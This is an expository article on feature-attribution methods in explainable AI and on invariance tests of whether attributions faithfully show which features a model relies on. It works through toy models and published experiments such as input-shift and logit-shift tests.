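# Invariance Tests of Whether an Explanation Identifies the Features a Model Relies On

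## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on example data. A network that recognises animals in photographs, for example, takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each kind of animal. The scores are easy to read, but finding out what in the input produced them is much harder, because single weights rarely stand for anything a person would recognise. The field of explainable AI consists largely of methods for finding this out.

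Most of these methods produce an attribution, which is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to the output. A feature here is one of the inputs, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. For an image, the attribution is usually drawn as a picture of the same size, called a saliency map. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns one (for a classifier, the score of a single class) and the attribution as a vector $\phi$ of $d$ numbers. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, which is too low for all the methods to be describing the same thing correctly.

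On the usual view, explanations should describe which features a model relies on. A model relies on a feature when changing that feature, while the others stay fixed, changes its output. Setting a feature to a chosen value and observing the effect on the output is called an intervention.

### A model with two features

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in all the collected data, perhaps because someone stored the same measurement in two columns. Each feature then predicts the output perfectly, but the model relies only on $x_1$. At the input (3, 3), setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves the output at 6, while setting $x_1$ to 0 reduces it to 0. Observing the model on the collected data can't reveal this difference because the two features are always equal there. Intervening does reveal it, but requires giving the model (3, 0), an input unlike any in the data.

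Changing one feature at a time can still miss a feature the model relies on. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the case of Alice, a woman with bad credit whose application fails. Changing only her gender or only her credit score would not have altered the decision, so a naive assessment finds that neither was a cause. The paper, however, names her gender as the actual cause. A rule that rejected applicants on either ground would behave this way, because Alice would still be rejected on the other ground. Each change would help an applicant rejected on that ground alone. So a feature that has no effect at one input may still affect the output at others. In $f = 2x_1$, changing $x_2$ makes no difference whatever value $x_1$ has, so the model ignores $x_2$ everywhere.

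Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and an explanation can be high in one and low in the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the wrong predictions, but every explanation would misdescribe the model. The paper warns about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of the reasons for it.

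Faithfulness also matters when a clinician checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, or when a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses both cases and shows that formal measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The two-feature example poses a milder difficulty. An explanation that split the credit evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be unfaithful, but it would look sensible to anyone who had seen only the data.

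### How the common methods assign scores

The oldest widely used method for images takes the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper's saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute slope across the colour channels. Its highest values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the output most.

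For $f = 2x_1$, the gradient is (2, 0) at (3, 3), as it is everywhere. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. This gives $(2 \times 3,\ 0 \times 3) = (6, 0)$, and these scores add up to the output. Both methods correctly give $x_2$ a score of zero, but a linear function is the easiest case.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the gradient fails on a curve barely more complicated. Their function is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 is what brought the output to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline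 $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. On the flat curve, with the baseline at 0, the method gives $x$ a score of 1. On the two-feature model, it gives (6, 0) from the baseline (0, 0) and (4, 0) from (1, 1). From (3, 0) it gives (0, 0), because the model ignores the only feature that differs from the baseline. An Integrated Gradients score is therefore always relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half and the baseline (1, 0) gives all the credit to $x_2$.

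Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient itself. Backpropagation computes gradients by passing values from the output back through the layers to the input. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation stops the value if the ReLU's own input was negative. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also stops it if the value coming back is negative, which removes the influence of units that would lower the score. The resulting pictures are much sharper but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, no longer show a true gradient, so a pixel's score can no longer be read directly as a rate of change.

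Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale and applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid recording where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the maps of the last convolutional layer and weight each one by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

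The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which is enough to separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph but not to pick out the cat's stripes. To recover that detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, point by point, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does not ask about slopes at all. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to hand back through the network, with the total staying the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each unit $i$ below it a share proportional to what $i$ fed into $k$, which is the activation $a_i$ times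 the connecting weight $w_{ik}$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

At (3, 3) the two-feature model has 6 to hand back. All of it goes to $x_1$, because the weight on $x_2$ is zero.

LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. Both run it on many altered copies of the input, each with some features present and the others masked, and fit a simple additive formula to the results: $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If $v(S)$ stands for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, then

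$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

The attribution depends on how we fill in the unknown features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ average zero in the data. We can fill in the unknown features with values that fit the known ones. Then knowing $x_2 = 3$ implies $x_1 = 3$, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 6, and averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3). We can instead fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Then knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at zero, and the attribution is (6, 0).

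In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) worked through nearly the same example, $f = x_1$ with two identical binary features. They concluded that independent filling is right because it corresponds to intervening on the inputs. However, it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as (0, 3).

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. The first kind of filling still credited body mass index, because it correlates with features in the model. That sort of answer is a poor guide for a person refused a loan. In a model of loan defaults, setting an applicant's top-ranked features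 to their average values lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking came from independent filling. The first kind did better in a simulated search for genes that drive a drug response, where the model was only a means of learning about the genes. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes to be causal, and spreading credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model.

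### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Calling a feature "causally relevant" can therefore mean that it causes the model's output or that it causes the real-world outcome the model is meant to predict. Janzing and colleagues separate these meanings by distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. We can learn what causes the output by changing those numbers, without altering the patient or applicant and without knowing how blood pressure and age affect one another.

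Several papers from the second half of 2026 pursue the other meaning. *CAS* (2026) points out that LIME and SHAP explain why a fitted model makes a prediction, and that a feature can be highly predictive merely as a proxy for something else. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define the effect they want as the difference in the expected outcome $Y$ when one sets a feature to a high value rather than a low one:

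$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$$

In small simulated systems, a feature's SHAP score can differ sharply from its effect on the outcome. When the outcome causes the feature, as a disease causes a fever, the feature gets a high SHAP score but has no effect on the outcome. When a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature that is also an input to the model, the first feature has a low SHAP score but a large effect. Both scores can still describe the model accurately.

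The two meanings conflict in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which takes a known causal graph of the features and passes credit back to upstream causes, for example from a gene to the protein that regulates it. Suppose that in the world $x_2$ causes $x_1$ and fixes it exactly. For $f = 2x_1$ at (3, 3), with the baseline (0, 0), the method then gives the attribution (0, 6), so all the credit goes to the feature that the model never uses. That result is sensible for a biologist looking for something to manipulate, but wrong as a description of what the model relies on. Reliance and faithfulness, as defined above, belong to the first meaning, as do invariance tests. They concern what causes the model's output, regardless of what causes the outcome in the world.

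### Why the right answer is usually unknown

Causes in the world are hard to establish. *CAS* needs a list of assumptions about how the data arose, and Michiels and colleagues could compare their results with an exact causal answer only in a synthetic benchmark. The causes of a model's output should be much easier to establish, since we can run the model on any input. For $f = 2x_1$, we can read the answer off the formula. But a real network's formula has millions of terms, and intervening on every combination of features is impractical for an image of 10,000 pixels.

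Testing only some combinations creates a different problem, because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. If someone scrambles the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and the score drops, the model may have relied on those pixels, or the drop may only reflect how unfamiliar the image is. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separates the effects of disturbing the data from flaws in the model or the attribution method. They were less worried about linear models, which is partly why the two-feature example is so clear.

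People cannot supply the answers either, because their judgements and labels reflect what the model should have used. For example, a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. A faithful attribution map would then highlight the leaf, and it would score lower if we measured how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the butterfly. Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need one.

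Researchers had no direct record of which features a model relies on, so they turned to indirect tests. They name a property that any faithful explanation should have, such as invariance under changes the model ignores, and look for violations. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues required that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions. Researchers can check this without knowing which features either network relies on.

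## Which changes should an explanation survive?

The rule that two networks with identical outputs must receive identical attributions is part of a broader requirement. An explanation should change when, and only when, the model's computation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found assumptions of this kind behind most existing tests of faithfulness. One is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful.

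Taken literally, the requirement that an explanation stay the same across nearby inputs with the same output is too strict. For example, a model that returns the larger of two features, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, outputs 3 at both (3, 2.9) and (2.9, 3). A slight increase in $x_1$ raises the output only at the first input, and a slight increase in $x_2$ raises it only at the second, so a faithful explanation has to change between them.

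Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) give a more careful version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They consider a transformation $\rho$ that leaves the model's output unchanged, so $f(\rho x) = f(x)$ for all $x$. Their example is a model that detects abnormal heartbeats wherever they occur in a recording. If we shift the recording in time, a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should stay the same (invariance). A saliency map $e$ should shift with the heartbeat (equivariance), so $e(\rho x) = \rho\, e(x)$. For the maximum of two features, $\rho$ swaps the features, and the attribution (1, 0) at (3, 2.9) correctly becomes (0, 1) at (2.9, 3).

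Not every change to a model should change its explanation. If we replace $2x_1$ by $5x_1$, the gradient goes from (2, 0) to (5, 0), but a saliency map that scales its highest value to white would look the same, as it should, because the model still relies on $x_1$ alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this argument for deep networks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ the upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a feature, then neither does the whole network, whatever random weights $g$ is given, so a faithful explanation keeps that feature's score at zero.

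### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires attributions to be the same for two functionally equivalent networks. A network with more weights than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and its random starting point may determine which one training produces. Attributions should not depend on which one that is.

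Gradients satisfy the axiom because the slope of a calculation done in steps is the product of the slopes of the steps (the chain rule). A network that doubles its input and then triples the result has a slope of $3 \times 2 = 6$, the same as one that multiplies by 6 directly. LRP replaces these slopes with finite ratios, for which the chain rule generally fails.

A roundabout way of computing $2x_1$ shows the failure. Let $h_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 6$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and let the output be $2h_1 - 2h_2 - 12$. The constants and the $x_2$ terms cancel, so this network equals $2x_1$ everywhere. At (3, 3), $h_1$ is 12 and $h_2$ is 3, so they contribute 24 and −6 to the output. The basic LRP rule divides the output of 6 in proportion to these contributions, giving 8 to $h_1$ and −2 to $h_2$. The 8 splits evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$, since each contributed 3 to $h_1$, and the −2 goes to $x_2$. The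 attribution is therefore (4, 2), whereas the direct version gave (6, 0). Without the added constants, LRP would have returned (6, 0) for both.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom, as expected, since SHAP uses only the model's outputs. It also lists SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

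An attribution describes how the output depends on the input features. This dependence is identical in the two versions of $2x_1$, so their attributions should be the same. An explanation of a network's internal parts should differ between them, because the two versions perform different arithmetic.

### When an invariance counts against a method

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned the demand for change into a general principle. Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning transformations of the data or the model that leave the method's output unchanged. If an invariance is incompatible with a task, we can reject the method for that task.

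The clearest example in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its pictures look strikingly like some saliency maps. Because its output is the same for every network, it can't help anyone debug a particular one. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same as they were for a model trained on the correct diagnoses, they don't explain anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

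An explanation that ignores the weights is rejected only for the task of identifying the features a model relies on. Adebayo and colleagues allow that it may still reflect the network's architecture, and it could be useful where knowing the architecture is enough.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that a saliency method should mirror the model's own sensitivity to transformations of the input, a requirement they call input invariance. Their test adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel its effect. Plain gradients pass this test.

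### Woodward's barometer

Before these tests existed, the philosopher James Woodward (2000) argued in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalisation can explain something only if it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Suppose that air pressure drives both a barometer's reading and the arrival of storms, so that the reading predicts the storms. If we fix the dial at randomly chosen readings, the correlation disappears. The ideal gas law, by contrast, still gives the right pressure after we heat the gas.

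How a change is made also matters. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial based on the air pressure will still find that the reading correlates with storms. Changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together has the same defect. Going from (3, 3) to (4, 4) raises the output of $2x_1$ by 2 but doesn't show which feature was responsible.

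The analogy with tests of explanations is limited because Woodward's account concerns the invariance of a relation, such as the one between temperature and pressure, while the tests concern the invariance of a description of a relation, the list of scores. A description can stay fixed for reasons unconnected with what it describes. Woodward saw a similar problem with generalisations, almost all of which are stable under some changes of background. For example, if all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, that would remain true if Mars were somewhere else. But this generalisation fails when we intervene on its own variables, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn the penny into a dime.

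Shifting an image and checking that its saliency map shifts too can show that the map follows the input, but it leaves open whether the model's output responds to each feature as the map's scores imply.

### Wrong maps that pass

The simple model $f = 2x_1$ shows what the tests can miss. Its gradient is the same at every input, and other good explanations of its slopes should not vary either.

A constant map that returns (0, 1) for every model and input is unaffected by changes to the input and gives functionally equivalent networks the same scores. It fails when the weights change, because it returns (0, 1) for both $5x_1$ and $3x_2$, which depend on different features. Invariance alone is easy to achieve. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that averaging any explanation over all of a model's symmetries makes it invariant, even if the original explanation is poor.

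A map of fresh random noise, by contrast, changes with every model, so it does well in a test that only rewards change. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for the structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two pictures are. The index includes the covariance between the two maps. Among maps whose expected covariance is not negative, those with zero covariance get the lowest expected similarity, and independent noise has zero covariance. Running the noise map twice on one model reveals the flaw, because the two results differ. Seeding the random number generator with the model's outputs on a fixed list of inputs would fix this. The noise would still be meaningless, but it would be repeatable, the same for equivalent networks and different for others.

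The swapped map is harder to catch. It computes the gradient and exchanges the two entries, so for $2x_1$ it returns (0, 2), which attributes the output to the wrong feature. It is as stable as the gradient across inputs and equivalent networks. It also depends on the weights. If randomisation turns the model into $0.3x_1 - 1.1x_2$, the map becomes (−1.1, 0.3). A constant shift of the inputs does not change the map because it does not change the gradient. The map even follows a relabelling of the features. If we exchange the two columns, the model becomes $2x_2$ and the map's entries switch places to give (2, 0).

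| Test on $f = 2x_1$ | Gradient (2, 0) | Constant (0, 1) | Fresh noise | Swapped (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every input | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same for equivalent networks | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Changes with random weights | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Survives a constant shift | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Follows a relabelling | yes | no | no | yes |
| Right when $x_1$ and $x_2$ change separately | yes | no | no | no |

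Only the last row separates the swapped map from the gradient. Starting from (3, 3), raising $x_2$ to 4 leaves the output at 6, and raising $x_1$ to 4 increases it to 8. Read as slopes, the swapped map's scores (0, 2) wrongly imply that raising $x_2$ adds 2 and raising $x_1$ changes nothing. If we raise both features together, the swapped map and the gradient both correctly imply a rise of 2.

With three or more features, exchanging two fixed entries no longer follows every relabelling, but other wrong maps do. For example, if we give each feature the sum of all the other features' gradients, every feature except $x_1$ gets a score of 2 for $2x_1$. For images, an indexing error could draw the map ten pixels too far to the right. This map still shifts with the picture (if the edges wrap around) and changes with the weights whenever the correct map does.

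### What a pass is worth

A failed test can refute an explanation, provided the transformation really left reliance unchanged, or really changed it, as the test assumes. Passing is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a single counterexample disproves faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a great many examples or even the entire input space. Even checking every input would not be enough, since the swapped map passes at every input and is still wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks with randomised weights and labels as necessary but not sufficient. Given the argument about lower layers that ignore a feature, such checks are necessary only when the change alters what the model relies on.

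Passing a test is still evidence for an explanation if a wrong explanation would probably have failed. That depends on which errors are likely. Someone who suspects that a method merely traces edges learns a good deal from randomising the model's weights, because an edge detector would fail the test. The same test would not detect a map displaced by ten pixels. Treating a pass as support therefore assumes that errors the test can't detect are rare.

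Another option is to add assumptions that tie the scores to the function. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature the function does not depend on always gets a score of zero, which rules out the swapped map. Completeness does not rule it out, because swapping the Integrated Gradients scores at (3, 3) gives (0, 6), which still adds up to the output. They also require linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of two models must be the weighted sum of their attributions. They cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which shows that these two requirements, together with completeness and implementation invariance, leave only path methods and averages of them. A path method accumulates the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input. For a linear model every path gives the same answer, so (6, 0) is the only attribution left for $2x_1$ at (3, 3) with a baseline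 of zero.

However, applying the zero-score rule to a trained network requires knowing which features the function ignores, and finding that out is most of the original problem.

The conditions also allow more than one attribution when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, while averaging over both orders of changing the features gives each feature one half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Changing one feature at a time does not settle the choice either. Setting $x_2$ to 2 leaves the output at 1, which suggests that only $x_1$ matters, but setting either feature to 0 lowers the output to 0.

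## Do explanations respect transformations the model ignores?

Some programs store black as 0 and white as 1, while others store black as −1 and white as 0. The pictures are the same, and a network built for one format needs only a small adjustment to work with the other. Kindermans and colleagues based their test of input invariance on this adjustment.

A neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, its bias: $z = w^\top x + b$. Suppose we add a fixed vector $m$ to every input. The weighted sum then changes by $w^\top m$, which is the same for every input, so a new bias can cancel it:

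$$b' = b - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top (x + m) + b' = w^\top x + b$$

If we change every first-layer bias in this way, the later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the second network gives each shifted input the same output that the first network gave the original. The slopes are also the same, because a bias does not affect them.

A single neuron with $w = 2$, no bias and the input $x = 0.5$ outputs 1. If the input is shifted by −1 to −0.5 and the bias becomes $0 - 2 \times (-1) = 2$ to compensate, the output is still $2 \times (-0.5) + 2 = 1$. But gradient times input changes from $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, so the feature now seems to count against the output rather than in favour of it, although only the encoding has changed.

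### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of small images of white handwritten digits on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used the construction above with a shift of −1 to make a second network, whose inputs had pixel values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The researchers then compared the saliency maps each method produced for the two networks.

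Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet (which looks for the input patterns that stimulate a network's neurons) each gave identical maps with and without the shift. None of them multiplies its result by the pixel values, and the shift doesn't change anything they use.

Gradient times input failed because it always gives a score of zero to a pixel with value 0, whatever the gradient. In the original encoding of these images, the black background has the value 0. After the shift, the fully white pixels in the strokes have the value 0, and the background gets positive or negative scores instead.

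Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of all zeros. The researchers defined the black baseline as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. In the second encoding, every pixel value drops by 1, and this lowest value drops from 0 to −1. The difference between image and baseline therefore stays the same, and so does the map. The baseline of all zeros doesn't change, so it represents a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second, and the maps differ.

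LRP failed for the same reason as the zero baseline. Kindermans and colleagues treat LRP as a case of Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes relevance back according to how far each input lies from a reference point, which in LRP is zero. PatternAttribution, a version that derives the reference point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, passed the test because adding a constant to the data leaves covariances unchanged.

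Even the black baseline fails if the shift varies from pixel to pixel. The researchers added a chequered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. The black baseline, a uniform image filled with the lowest value, then no longer corresponded to black at every pixel, and the pattern showed up in the attributions with either baseline.

They then designed a shift to produce a picture of their choice. If $g$ is the gradient for one particular digit $x$, gradient times input after the shift is $g \odot (x + m)$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. To make this equal a desired map $\hat{s}$, one solves for the shift:

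$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{g} - x$$

For $\hat{s}$, Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat, and they limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The network's prediction did not change. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with both baselines all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Of the attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution did not show the cat. The cat is easy to see in the map, but they point out that a similar distortion in an audio or language model would be much harder to spot.

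### Should the baseline move with the data?

A defender of Integrated Gradients could reply that whoever re-encodes the data should re-encode the baseline too. For the neuron with $w = 2$, the baseline 0 gives a score of $(0.5 - 0) \times 2 = 1$. The shift turns that baseline into −1, and the score is again $(-0.5 + 1) \times 2 = 1$. Leaving the baseline at 0 gives $(-0.5 - 0) \times 2 = -1$, which is also correct, but for a different comparison. The second neuron outputs 2 at the input 0 and 1 at the input −0.5, so going from that baseline to the input lowers the output by 1.

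Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn this reply into an axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires the attribution to stay the same when we replace a feature $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$, transform the baseline in the same way, and adjust the function to undo the change. In their example, a model takes temperature as an input, and the attribution to temperature should not depend on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

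Since $c$ and $d$ may differ between features, the axiom also covers the chequered pattern and the cat. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, so if we add the cat to the baseline as well as to the images, the cat disappears from the map. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that, among path methods whose path never reverses direction in any feature, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry, which requires interchangeable features with equal values to get equal scores.

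Plain gradients, which passed the shift test, fail this one. A slope of 1 per degree Fahrenheit becomes 1.8 per degree Celsius. Integrated Gradients gives the same result in either unit because it multiplies the slope by a difference in temperature, and 18 degrees Fahrenheit times 1 equals 10 degrees Celsius times 1.8. A slope that changes with its unit is not wrong, but ranking temperature against blood pressure by the size of their slopes gives a result that depends on the units chosen. Pixels share a unit, so the problem rarely arises for images.

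Kindermans and colleagues anticipated part of the reply, remarking that many of the failing methods would pass if one first normalised the data to counter the shift. They consider this a case-by-case fix, since other transformations would need other corrections. The reply also helps only people who know that there is a baseline to move. Gradient times input and LRP do not require one to be chosen, so users may not realise that 0 is the baseline. Affine scale invariance specifies how a baseline should change once chosen, but not whether to choose black, white or grey.

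So the shift test finds a real defect, but a narrower one than the cat example suggests. The defect is in methods that treat 0 as the absence of a feature, regardless of what 0 represents.

An explanation that depends only on the model's outputs for different inputs avoids the issue. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that all its versions of causal explanation satisfy input invariance. The paper reports that general statements about LIME are difficult because LIME fits an additional model to local perturbations, and these models vary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests how reliable gradients are under changes to a network's parameters that leave its function the same, and describes the constant-shift test as the input-side counterpart.

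### Which output is the explanation about?

Something similar can happen at the other end of the network. A classifier usually computes one raw score $f_i$ per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the added number may depend on the input. Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits therefore keeps the probabilities the same for every input but changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

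Suppose a two-class model has the logits $2x_1$ and 0, so its probabilities depend only on $x_1$. Adding the same term to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but it can change the gradients. Adding $5x_2$ gives $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and $5x_2$. The gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), so $x_2$ looks more important than $x_1$. Adding $-2x_1$ to the original logits instead gives 0 and $-2x_1$, and the gradient of the first logit is zero everywhere.

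Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same quantity to every logit of VGG19, a standard network for classifying photographs. The quantity was 10 times the sum, over all channels, of the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM, computed as usual from a logit, then highlighted the upper left corner, whether the picture contained a football, a maze drawn on grass or a dog. When they computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead, the maps were the same as for the original network.

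Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a network that recognises horses by a watermark on the photographs. A map that highlights the watermark would correctly expose a fault in that network. The altered VGG19 has no such fault, since its predictions depend on the corner no more than before.

A network's logits can contain a shared term even if nobody has tampered with the network. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so training does not push such a term in either direction. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on image networks by freezing the earlier layers and training only a final classification layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in that layer changes neither the predictions nor the loss.

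They compared two such layers on a grid of pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the positive LRP attribution for "bighorn" fell on the bighorn sheep. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other. They then trained final layers with binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately and so penalises a shared term. The explanations for these layers were consistently more concentrated on the right objects, across several kinds of pretraining and many attribution methods. As with the butterfly and its leaf, a map concentrated on the sheep isn't necessarily more faithful. But the comparison of the two equivalent layers doesn't depend on where the map should fall, because an explanation meant to account for the predictions should give both layers the same share.

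In language models, the term shared by all logits can be larger than the differences between them. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives its predicted next word a logit of around −100. LRP scores must sum to the logit they explain, so they mostly divide up an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary or, where there is a natural alternative word, explains the difference between the two words' logits.

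The gradient of a logit is still a correct description of that logit. In the altered two-class model, the first logit does depend on $x_2$, since raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the logit by 5. The explanation is faithful to the logit but not to the probability. Most people who ask why a network labeled an image "dog" want to understand the classification, so an explanation of a single logit is usually not what they need.

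A drawback of explaining the probability directly is that its gradient is close to zero when the model is very confident. At (3, 3), the two-class model assigns the first class a probability of about 0.998, whose gradient is roughly (0.005, 0). This gradient points to the right feature, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that in such cases even a little noise from training can obscure the signal.

The difference between two logits has neither problem. Any term the logits share cancels, and in the example the difference is $2x_1$, whose gradient is (2, 0) however confident the model is. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply this to HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM in which the map for each class sums to that class's logit. They prove that adding the same matrix to every class's map never changes the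 predicted probabilities. Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels the added matrix.

This mattered in practice because they wanted to train networks to rely less on backgrounds by penalising attributions that fall there. With ordinary maps, a network could reduce the penalty by moving its attributions off the background without changing its predictions.
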